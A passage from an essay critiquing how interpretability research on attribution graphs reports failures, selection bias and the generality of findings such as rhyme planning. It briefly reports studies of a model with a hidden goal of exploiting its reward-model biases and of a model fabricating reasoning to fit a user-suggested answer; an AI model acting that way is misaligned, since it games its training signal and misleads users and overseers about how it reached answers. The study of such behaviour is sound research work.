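These publications came from searches for work that uses the method, so they are not a random sample of the field. They are also not independent, because everyone who wrote the Goodfire study or the library paper also signed the August 2025 report, and the May post announces the same library. The six rows therefore reflect the reporting habits of about three groups. Even in a random sample of six publications, finding no failure rate would be compatible (at 95% confidence) with up to 39% of all such publications giving one.

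The table also leaves out Anthropic's later research on circuits, such as a 2025 paper by Kamath and colleagues on tracing attention. It omits the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 too, in which Anthropic describes experimenting with attribution graphs as a practical tool in its alignment assessment. The table therefore cannot show whether Anthropic, which introduced the method, now reports failures differently.

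### Starting from a known answer

Most of the 2025 work tried to reproduce existing findings. This is a sensible way to check new software, and it gives researchers a better test of success than whether a graph looks convincing. It also means they mostly traced prompts on which they had reason to expect a good result.

Goodfire's task was to complete the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. Goodfire chose the task partly because the known mechanism relies heavily on MLPs, which transcoders are built to imitate. A task that depended mainly on attention would have been a harder test.

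The team computed one graph and took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely outputs, which gave up to 160 features. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt, each with a different starting year, to see how each feature responded. They "hand selected" the features with especially clear or interesting interpretations and present nine of them.

Some of the nine features do not behave as the task requires. The feature with the most influence on the output "18" strongly promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another feature, ranked 14th of 137, promotes years that are too early. The team found similar mismatches between the text that activates a feature and its effect on the output for many features, and they say the reason is unclear. They also suggest that combining results from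 many prompts might have removed distracting features and left a cleaner circuit.

This disclosure is useful because it shows readers that a graph may broadly support a known mechanism and still contain parts that make little sense. But readers cannot tell whether the puzzling features are exceptions without knowing how many of the others were uninterpretable.

Hanna and colleagues include two case studies, both of which repeat Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments on Gemma-2-2B. In one, they replaced "Texas" features with "California" features in a Dallas prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The effect was in the predicted direction but much weaker than in Haiku, where "Sacramento" reached 97%.

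Which prompt produced these numbers is not entirely clear. The text and the caption give it as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the heading of the probability chart has "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Without a log of every prompt, readers can't tell whether the difference is a slip or the researchers tried both wordings.

Hanna and colleagues repeat the earlier warnings about error nodes and frozen attention but do not show a graph that failed because of either one. They also point out that nobody had yet used circuits to study refusal, jailbreaks or unfaithful reasoning systematically, although case studies had covered all three.

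The bluntest general admission is in the August 2025 report, where Lindsey and colleagues write that "in many cases" error nodes are "simply too prevalent" and block them from tracing the important circuits. They do not say how many cases they mean, which prompts were affected, or how many of the 7,000 or more graphs on Neuronpedia anyone had managed to explain. Someone planning a study therefore learns that the problem is common but cannot estimate how often to expect it.

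They also describe a failure that would be hard to spot in any single graph. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition do not seem to recover this structure. Instead, they show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of inputs. Each graph can be readable and account for the answer to its prompt while missing how the model organises numbers as a whole, so a tally based on readability would probably count it as a success.

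In its May 2025 post, Anthropic instead invited the public to look for interesting circuits and supplied graphs "that we haven't yet analyzed" as inspiration. Someone still chose the prompts, but not because the team had already found a good explanation in the graphs. Publishing unanalyzed graphs takes little work, and if outsiders recorded which ones they could explain, their records would be less biased than a collection of finished case studies.

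### Tracing in bulk

He et al. worked on a much larger scale. They had a version of Gemma-2-2B write short programs in Python, Java and C++. They then used GPT-4o to label each line as correct or incorrect, and computed a graph for each line. They reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as its number of edges and the influence of its error nodes, and trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the line was correct.

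In Python, the classifier ranks a randomly chosen faulty line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one about 80% of the time, compared with about 50%, or chance, for the methods based on the model's output probabilities. It is not yet a practical bug detector, because catching 95% of the faulty lines would mean flagging 78% of the correct ones too.

Nobody has to read the graphs for this to work, so a failure rate based on whether a person found them satisfying would make little sense here. There are still failures that He and colleagues could have counted:

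- They skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, but do not say how many, or whether the total of 7,996 lines includes them.
- When pruning left a graph with fewer than two nodes, they gave it a default set of values, mostly zeros. They do not report how often this happened.
- They give one worked example of fixing a bug by suppressing a feature, and mention that amplifying other features also worked. They do not say how many such fixes they attempted.

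The length limit could affect their conclusions. They report that the classifier improves as programs get longer, with its ranking score rising from about 80% to nearly 92% for programs of up to 30 lines. But the model's input includes about 140 characters of fixed instructions, plus the task description and any earlier lines of code. If the limit applies to all of this text, few ordinary 30-line programs would pass it in full, and the improvement might partly reflect which long programs and which of their lines remained.

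He and colleagues also treat heavy influence from error nodes as a sign that the model's own reasoning is uncertain. In a case study, it would usually suggest that the method had failed. Both could be true of faulty code, since the model may be uncertain about strange code and the transcoder may reconstruct the model's activations poorly. The classifier can use the signal whatever its cause, but the signal is weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

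Other researchers have started to use graphs as one step in a longer procedure. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens from a model's written reasoning and turns them into compact graphs for whole sentences. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analyses model errors on benchmarks and reports that 23 of 57 "clean" cases received a detailed graph analysis. Outcomes like this tend to be harder to find than technical settings. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, gives the exact pruning thresholds, 80% for features and 95% for edges. These help others to rebuild a graph but not to predict whether they will understand it.

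In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still read the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* offer ways to automate some of this work. Automation could make honest reporting much easier, because a program can try every prompt on a list and record each result.

Automated annotation could also repeat earlier studies' selection of graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests its annotation system on 15 reference graphs taken from Hanna and colleagues, and lists this narrow set of tasks as a limitation. If those graphs became references because people had managed to annotate them, the system's good performance on them is weak evidence that it would work on messy ones. The paper also suggests using the system to search widely for interesting graphs. A search over thousands of prompts will turn up striking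 examples even if most graphs are useless, so any report of the results would need to include the number of prompts searched.

### A fuller record from an image model

Mazur and colleagues come closest to a full account of their search. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into a picture in four steps, guided by a written prompt. Each of their graphs explains why one feature, such as a feature for the colour red, was active at one step, not why the whole picture came out as it did.

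They inspected roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and examined 50 to 100 nodes in each. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test later succeeded. This rule stops researchers from dropping a case without saying so when its intervention fails. Readers of the March 2025 papers cannot rule out that cases were dropped this way.

They then ran ten of their intervention experiments on sets of 8 to 17 prompts or scenes, with several pictures for each. Annotators compared pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them, and chose from answers fixed in advance. As a result, the paper contains failures with proper denominators:

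- The model often draws a cat when asked for a room without one. Mazur and colleagues found features for emptiness and amplified them, but the cat was absent from only 10 of 80 pictures, compared with 7 of 80 without the intervention.
- An intervention designed to stop the model from defaulting to red produced the requested colour in 82% of pictures overall. For a blue strawberry, it destroyed the fruit in all 30.
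- No intervention produced a bicycle with square wheels. The nearest result was square outlines around round wheels.

These are failure rates for interventions, and the paper reports no equivalent for graphs. Dividing 86 by 150 would not give one, because the 86 validation graphs are those used in the case studies, several graphs can serve a single hypothesis, and a readable graph might not suggest anything to test. Mazur and colleagues warn that the 86 are "not an independent sample". A complete record would include how many of the 150 graphs they gave up on and why.

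Their results also show how much a success rate can depend on the judge. In one experiment, they tried to make a baseball bat look like a plain stick, keeping its shape but removing its identity. Human annotators counted 87.5% of the pictures as successes. An AI model given the same instructions counted only 37.5%, mainly because it still labelled many objects as clear bats when people no longer recognised them as bats. The gap was much smaller in most of the other experiments, but its size here is a reason for researchers to expect some disagreement about whether a graph is "satisfying".

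### Why an average score is not a failure rate

Studies that trace many prompts tend to report an average, such as a mean replacement score or a mean correlation between predicted and observed effects. An average can hide how many individual cases went wrong. Mazur and colleagues illustrate this by reporting both the average and the number of cases that went wrong.

The researchers measured the share of links in a graph that run between the text and image parts of the model, and expected it to fall as the picture takes shape. In a second image generator, SD3.5-medium, the average share fell from 21.5% to 12.4%, but it fell for only 12 of the 20 features they traced. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the pattern had carried over to the new model and would miss the eight features that did not show it.

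The same problem affects scores for graphs. Suppose a graph needs a replacement score of at least *t* to be worth reading, and the average score *m* is higher than *t*. Since no score can exceed 1, the share of graphs below the threshold can be anything from zero up to a limit of (1 − *m*) / (1 − *t*). The August 2025 report gives a replacement score of 0.723 for one GPT-2 transcoder. If this is an average over prompts and the threshold is 0.5, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every graph scored 0.723, to about 55%, if just over half scored slightly below 0.5 and the rest scored 1.

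Mazur and colleagues switched off individual features in the original model and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. For image features, the rank correlation averaged 0.68 but ranged from 0.35 to 0.90 across graphs. Reporting this range lets readers see that at least one graph was a poor guide to the model, though not how many were. Listing each graph's score would let readers apply their own threshold.

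The August 2025 report uses averages to compare transcoders, and they work well for that. If two transcoders are tested on the same prompts, the one with the higher average probably captures more of the computation, and it doesn't matter much that nobody has defined a readable graph. The choice of prompts matters more when someone uses the average to predict results in their own work. Lindsey and colleagues describe their 260 scoring prompts as curated, while Ameisen and colleagues describe their 260 as randomly sampled. An average over curated prompts may not predict results on ordinary text well.

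An average also covers only the graphs that researchers computed and kept. A prompt too long to trace has no score, so it cannot lower the average, even though it is as much a failure as an unreadable graph for the person who wanted it explained.

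## What a hand-picked success can and cannot show

Since most studies do not report how often they failed, readers have to decide what to conclude from the successes alone. That depends on the claim. Take the Dallas prompt, where Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" partly by way of "Texas". People might cite its graph in support of any of these:

| Claim | For the Dallas prompt | What the graph and its interventions show |
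|---|---|---|
| The mechanism occurs on this prompt. | Haiku uses a Texas step to complete this sentence. | Good evidence that it does |
| The mechanism is common in this prompt family. | Haiku uses a step like this for most cities. | Only that it does so at least once |
| The mechanism is common in the model. | Haiku often reasons in several steps without writing them down. | Even less, since questions about capitals may be unusual |
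| The method usually works. | The next prompt someone tries will probably give a readable graph. | Only that the method can work |

The first claim is about existence, and the next two are about prevalence, the share of prompts in a stated population on which a mechanism operates. A success that researchers picked because it came out well gives almost no information about prevalence. In a family of 10,000 addition problems, it shows only that the mechanism operates on at least one. If they had drawn one problem at random and found the mechanism there, they could rule out a prevalence below 5% (at 95% confidence), because a single random draw would find a mechanism that rare less than 5% of the time.

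The claim about the method can also be true or false independently of the claims about the model. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of their poems, and they give two possible reasons. Their transcoder may have lacked the right features for the rest, which would be a failure of the method, or Haiku may not always plan, which would be a fact about the model.

Some readers generalize further, from one model to language models in general. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) considers what a finding from one model implies about unstudied models, and points out that there are no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of models. Variation between prompts makes generalizing even harder.

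Even a claim about a single prompt relies on evidence from other text, because calling a feature "Texas" is a claim about what it responds to in general. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that makes a model produce the masculine article "el" in a sentence about a doctor. To conclude that the model is biased about doctors, researchers need to know that the neuron is active if and only if the person is a doctor, because it might instead be responding to the person's gender. Once they have established this, they can use the neuron to detect bias in a single example.

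### The case for choosing examples

Lindsey and colleagues claim only that the mechanisms they describe exist in some cases. They validated each case only after picking it, which strengthens the evidence for that case but doesn't show that it is typical.

Lindsey and colleagues justify their approach by arguing that researchers do not yet know what to look for. They call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no agreed set of basic concepts, and they expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step. Simpler tools may then be enough to test it. They began their study of poems, for example, by looking for evidence that Haiku improvises its rhymes, and did not think of planning until they saw the features. They add that people who find the mechanism they expected may easily overlook others at work on the same prompt.

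Two of the paper's co-authors, Olah and Jermyn, had already made a fuller version of this argument in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that mature sciences can rely on summary statistics because they have already narrowed down the hypotheses worth comparing, but that in a young field a precise number may not measure what researchers think it does. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, a group of datasets that look completely different when plotted but have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. They also give an example from their own team, where the statistics for a new way of training interpretable features looked promising until someone inspected the features.

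In place of a significance test, they propose the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it must come from the object under study rather than from noise or the instrument. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope, which they argue would be convincing even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and never reported them.

Olah and Jermyn are right that one example can show that something exists, but Hooke's drawing of cells in cork could not show whether other living things had cells too. Biologists settled that in the nineteenth century by examining many more plants and animals. Olah and Jermyn seem to accept this order, since they remark that once you recognise cells, you can count them.

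Their case against summary statistics is also a weak reason not to count attempts. If researchers report that they tried 40 prompts and understood ten, readers learn how the researchers arrived at the graphs they present. The count of ten does depend on a subjective judgement of what they understood, but readers still have the graphs and can judge them for themselves instead of relying on a score.

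### Where the structure comes from

A striking pattern is evidence about a model only if it could not have come from another source. Olah and Jermyn give the cautionary example of saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. Some of these maps look highly structured, but most of that structure comes from the original picture.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how Adebayo and colleagues exposed this problem in 2018 by resetting all of a model's parameters to random values. This erased everything the model had learned, yet many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. In many cases, a simple edge detector with no access to the model produced a very similar image.

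The problem may be much broader. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time reported regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that similar false findings are common in AI interpretability, and that several kinds of methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. These include sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders, and even some causal analyses.

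Some of an attribution graph's structure could also come from the wording of the prompt, the transcoder, or the person who groups and labels the features. The simplified Dallas diagram has only six groups, and someone who knew the capital of Texas could have drawn most of it without examining the model, so its neatness is not much evidence of how the model works.

The interventions are far better evidence than the labelled graphs. Each time the researchers swapped in another state's features, Haiku named that state's capital, and it is hard to see how bad labels or a tidy drawing could cause that. Rather than rely on intuition about the graphs, researchers could train a transcoder on a randomised copy of a model, show people graphs from both the original and the copy without saying which is which, and count how often they find a convincing story in each.

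### What the critics object to

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, appeared seven weeks after Anthropic published its two papers. It argues that researchers often announce that a neuron or circuit has a single role, and then other people find exceptions. This criticism of the wider field also applies to attribution graphs, which the commentary does not discuss.

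One of its examples is a neuron in the language model BERT. The sentences that activated it most strongly shared a compelling pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different collection of text. In another example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla seemed to use for one task. Those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In both cases, the original observation may have been accurate, but it would be a mistake to assume that it held more widely.

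The commentary then concludes that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Its evidence is a short list of disappointments, which is also hand-picked. Hand-picked examples, whether successes or failures, can't establish how often a method works.

The objection to hand-picked examples predates attribution graphs. Leavitt and Morcos complain that researchers too often assume, without checking, that an example represents the phenomenon it illustrates. They warn that judging visualisations by eye can lead to unintentional cherry-picking. They recommend showing where an example falls in the full distribution, so readers can see whether it is ordinary or extreme.

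They also consider proof of existence a weak result unless there was strong evidence against the thing existing. By this standard, the planning result is informative because the researchers expected improvisation and there was little earlier evidence of planning in language models. The Dallas prompt adds less to the case that two-step recall exists, because several earlier studies had already found it. It mainly contributes detail about how the steps fit together.

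Readers generalise from these examples. IBM's article about the Anthropic papers, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, titles its section on poetry "A planning machine" and reports that Claude "often picks rhyming words in advance". The "often" follows Lindsey and colleagues, who write that the model "often activates" features for candidate rhymes before it starts a line. They state the limits of their claims clearly elsewhere, but few readers will apply a general disclaimer to each later sentence that sounds like a statement about frequency.

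The cases people can understand may differ in kind from the rest. Räuker and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They argue that some computations are probably easier for humans to understand than others. If so, showcasing the easy ones makes a method look better than it is, and may steer the field towards methods that can explain only simple processes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a similar problem "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is there. Researchers have deliberately studied simple tasks, which gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary task.

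Some studies of individual neurons suggest that the legible parts of a network can be unrepresentative, but the evidence is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which neurons that responded selectively to one class of input were no more important to performance than neurons whose responses were hard to interpret, and perhaps less. In another case, switching off a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. However, a study of language networks found that switching off neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones. None of these studies tested attribution graphs, so it is still unclear whether readable graphs are unrepresentative in the same way.

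There are some good arguments for presenting hand-picked successes. Räuker and colleagues accept that individual successes can illustrate a method and provide specific insights. They ask researchers to state explicitly when a method succeeds only in limited cases, and Lindsey and colleagues did so.

Some case studies go beyond a single prompt. One examines a model with a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the systems that score its answers. The researchers found a feature for these biases and checked it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that formatting. In their study of refusals, the researchers computed graphs for 200 harmful requests from a public benchmark and looked for features that were influential across them.

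These checks give some evidence about prevalence, but a feature can be active without being important. When the model with the hidden goal recommended putting chocolate in soup, the bias features were active, but other paths contributed more to the answer. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

Reviewers could also routinely ask for this kind of evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a tool that checks claims about circuits against a list of criteria, such as whether the result holds on data the researchers did not use to find it and whether they cherry-picked it. The tool is instructed to treat missing evidence as a failed check. This rule is strict but sensible for prompt selection, because only the researchers know what else they tried.

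### An invented example of selection by legibility

Suppose a model answers questions about state capitals in one of two ways. On 60% of prompts it uses two steps, and on the other 40% it uses a memorised shortcut. (Haiku used both on the Dallas prompt, but the arithmetic is easier if each prompt has only one.) Suppose also that researchers can read the graph for 35% of the two-step prompts but only 10% of the shortcut prompts. These numbers are made up. If the researchers try 1,000 prompts, they get:

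| | Two steps | Shortcut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Readable graphs | 600 × 0.35 = 210 | 400 × 0.10 = 40 | 250 |
| Messy graphs | 390 | 360 | 750 |

Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 are readable, and 210 of those (84%) show two steps. Researchers who look only at readable graphs would conclude that the model uses two steps 84% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Their estimate is too high only because the two-step mechanism is easier to read than the other one, not because anyone misread a graph or hid a result.

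In general, if a share *p* of prompts use two steps, and researchers can read a share *a* of the two-step graphs and *b* of the shortcut graphs, then the share of readable graphs that show two steps is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

This equals *p* only when *a* = *b* (unless every prompt uses the same mechanism).

Interventions would not correct the error. Suppose the researchers test all 250 readable graphs with a perfect intervention, which confirms two steps in 210 cases and a shortcut in 40. They now have excellent evidence about each of those prompts, but their estimate is still 84%. Interventions can rule out readable graphs that are wrong, but they provide no information about the 750 untested prompts.

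Trying more prompts does not help either, because it would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer. With 250 readable graphs, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%. With 2,500, it narrows to between 83% and 85%.

The bias could also go the other way. Long chains of internal steps are harder to trace, so shortcuts may well be easier to read than two-step reasoning. If we swap the two rates, the researchers can read 60 two-step graphs and 140 shortcut graphs, and only 30% of the readable graphs show two steps. Unless we know which mechanism is easier to read, we cannot tell whether a published share of two-step graphs is too high or too low.

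In the original example, researchers know that at least 210 of the 1,000 prompts use two steps and at least 40 use a shortcut. The 750 prompts with messy graphs could all be either, so the true share that use two steps is between 21% and 96%. Reporting this very wide range would be better than reporting 84%, but researchers can calculate it only if they kept count of the messy graphs.

To narrow the range, the researchers need evidence about the prompts with messy graphs that does not depend on reading those graphs. For example, they could suppress the state features they found on readable prompts in a random sample of all 1,000 prompts and see how often the answer changes. Interventions would then measure how common the mechanism is, as well as confirm it in chosen cases.

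### When selection does no harm

Selection does not bias the estimate if it is unrelated to the mechanism. If researchers could read 25% of the graphs for each mechanism, they would have 150 two-step graphs and 100 shortcut graphs, and would correctly estimate the two-step share at 60%. But they would need to know something about the messy graphs to be sure that the rates were equal.

Hand-picking is also harmless when one counterexample is enough. A single poem in which Haiku demonstrably plans its rhyme refutes the claim that language models never plan ahead, however many poems the researchers examined. Similarly, one case from Lindsey and colleagues disproves the claim that a model's written reasoning always reflects how it got its answer. In that case, Haiku worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested and made up an intermediate result to fit.

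A hand-picked success is particularly useful in safety work, where people often want to know whether a model ever does something. Finding a hidden goal shows that the model has one, however long the search took. But a single example does not show that a behavior is common, which is easy to forget when the example is memorable.

A long search also makes a false counterexample more likely. If a test for a mechanism has a 5% false positive rate and researchers run it on 40 prompts where the mechanism is absent, there is an 87% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^40, assuming the errors are independent). If they publish only that prompt, it will look to readers like proof that the mechanism exists.

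The number of attempts can matter even when the claim is only that something exists. It matters little for a result like the capital swaps, where several different interventions each produced a specific answer that the researchers could predict in advance. It matters much more when the evidence is a small change in probability or a label that seems to fit. In those cases, researchers can repeat the test with new wordings of the same prompt and report how many repeats succeed.

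## Testing the rhyming-couplet finding on many couplets

Several groups have looked for the mechanism from the rhyming-couplet case study in other models, using hundreds of couplets instead of a few. Their work is a good test of how far a finding from a showcase example extends.

In the original study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line, writing something sensible and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads up to it.

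When the researchers traced "rabbit" back through the graph, they found an important part of the mechanism at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. At that point, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise instead.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and changed the words before it from "like a starving" to "a powerful". In another test, they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and switched on a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They repeated this intervention at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only when applied at the line break.

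The earlier tests all used the carrot couplet. The broadest test instead used a random sample of 25 poems. The researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, they presumably tried both words on every poem and succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts. They do not say where the poems came from or exactly what counted as a success, and one of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

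### Planned words in about half of the poems

The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers inserted. The only evidence of how often it plans on its own is a footnote in which Lindsey and colleagues report planned words in about half of their poems. They leave open whether Haiku made no plan in the other half or the transcoder missed it.

Suppose Haiku plans in a share *p* of poems, and the transcoder has features for the planned word in a share *d* of those. The researchers will then find planned words in *p* × *d* of the poems, and many combinations give one half:

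| | Haiku always plans | Haiku usually plans | Haiku plans half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems examined | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Poems in which Haiku plans | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Share of plans that the transcoder detects | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Poems with planned-word features | 50 | 50 | 50 |

To choose between the columns, the researchers would need a separate estimate of how many plans the transcoder misses, not more poems.

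The true share could even be below half, because a feature for a likely rhyme might be active at the line break without Haiku using it. If that happens in 20% of the poems where Haiku does not plan, and the transcoder detects every real plan, then Haiku plans in only 37.5% of poems. For every 100 poems, the transcoder would detect 37.5 real plans and 12.5 false ones.

### Qwen-3 on 985 first lines

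*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is the follow-up closest in method to the original Haiku study, and it presents evidence of the finding's limits. Ameisen was also a core contributor to the Haiku study and the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*.

They argue that a model plans for a word only if it has an internal representation of that word, or of a concept, that meets two conditions:

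- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce the word later on.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word.

The second condition rules out cases where a model only represents an answer early. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may cause it to output "Austin" two words later. But it would output "is" first regardless of which city was the capital, so it has not planned backward.

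Hanna and Ameisen studied five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with tasks that require planning only one word ahead. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made the models that had succeeded worse at choosing "an". The method can therefore detect short-range planning, so the result is more informative when the method finds little planning in couplets.

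They had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 new first lines on 43 topics, from coming of age to animals and wildlife, so that the models could not recite couplets memorised in training. They publish the topics, the prompt and the data, so readers know much more about where these couplets came from than about the poems in the Haiku study. However, they report sampling five couplets per prompt, which would give only 215 lines, not 985, if they used one prompt per topic.

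Each model then wrote a second line. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time and the smaller ones less often. Hanna and Ameisen kept only the couplets that rhymed and computed graphs for at most 100 of them per model, tracing back from the rhyming word.

This filter selects couplets by what the model wrote, so it does not favour couplets with readable graphs. If anything, it should make planning look more common than it is, since a model that plans its rhyme presumably rhymes more often. Because of the filter, the graphs for different models may come from different couplets, and they cannot show what happens when a model fails to rhyme.

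In the larger models, they found a mechanism that looks mostly like improvisation. The model begins the second line with little planning. As the line nears its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry make the model attend back to the end of the first line. This brings forward information about the rhyming sound, which the model uses to choose the last word.

They tested the two conditions by suppressing the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosting those for a different one. The two largest models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without this intervention, then had the model finish each line while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both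 cases, so the earlier words written under the intervention had done little to make that rhyme more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even large models seldom plan far ahead. They found possible exceptions in the 14-billion-parameter model, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". These features occurred in only a small minority of couplets and seem to plan a short phrase rather than a whole line.

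Their evidence is much broader than a single showcase example, but they give no number for "seldom". They do not report how many of the graphs, up to 500 in total, showed the mechanism they describe or how many were too messy to interpret. They also acknowledge that their automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of these features, so the steering tests may understate how much these models plan.

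### Two studies across model families

Two other studies in 2026 did not use transcoders, so they could cover more models. In *What's the Plan?* (January 2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude write 1,050 first lines, 105 for each of ten rhyming sounds, and set aside 20 per sound for testing.

They used the remaining 85 lines per sound to compute a steering vector for each pair of sounds, which is the difference between the model's average internal activity on lines ending in one sound and on lines ending in the other. They then added this vector at a single token while the model read a new first line, and generated the second line 50 times for each test line. In nearly all the models, adding the vector at the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes.

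This result alone does not show planning. A model that improvises also has to get the rhyme sound from the first line, so changing the sound recorded there would change its rhyme too.

The second test by Maar and colleagues is more informative. They took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the final word, and asked each model to supply the missing word. All 23 models restored the original rhyming sound more often than chance, even though the prompt contained no instruction to rhyme. The remaining words must have made that sound more likely. On this basis, the researchers call implicit planning a universal mechanism.

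A shared topic may explain part of this effect. A first line ending in "night" is often about the night, so the second line may mention stars and end in "bright" for that reason. The comparison with chance does not rule this out, because it uses the average rate for other rhyming sounds, which go with other topics.

In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui asked more specifically whether models use a plan stored at the line break. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal state at one token, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line.

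They then tested whether the models use this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the internal state at one token from one run into the other. This is called activation patching. They used five pairs and sampled 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared in four of the models when they patched every layer at once:

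| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and at the best single layer the rate in Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other 13 models is far too large to be sampling error.

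The two studies largely agree on the facts. Both found that the last word of the first line controls the rhyme in most models, and that the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B but hardly at all in Qwen3 or Llama-3. Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, uses the line break. Size therefore can't fully explain which models use the line break, since this model with 9 billion parameters does and one with 70 billion does not.

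The two studies differ mainly in what they count as planning. Maar and colleagues count any information at the end of the first line that shapes both the rhyme and the words before it, and they find planning in all 23 models they tested. Ma and Rui look for models that move information about the rhyme to the line break and work from there, and they find this in one of 14 models. A figure for how common planning is in language models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

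Maar and colleagues also seem to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in some of the same Qwen models. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, so it had a strong cue regardless of the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving those words as the only cue, so their test can detect much weaker preparation. Both results could be correct if Qwen models prepare for their rhymes only slightly.

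Neither study provides strong evidence that models plan a particular word, the most striking part of the Haiku finding. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the two Gemma models between "night" and "light", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in one and 50 in the other. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

### Smaller models and a misleading match

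The most direct comparison comes from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), who gave the carrot prompt itself to Gemma-2-2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," and they found no sign of planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so their working hypothesis is that the model improvised. The same procedure did find planning in some of the model's programming answers, so it can detect planning in this model.

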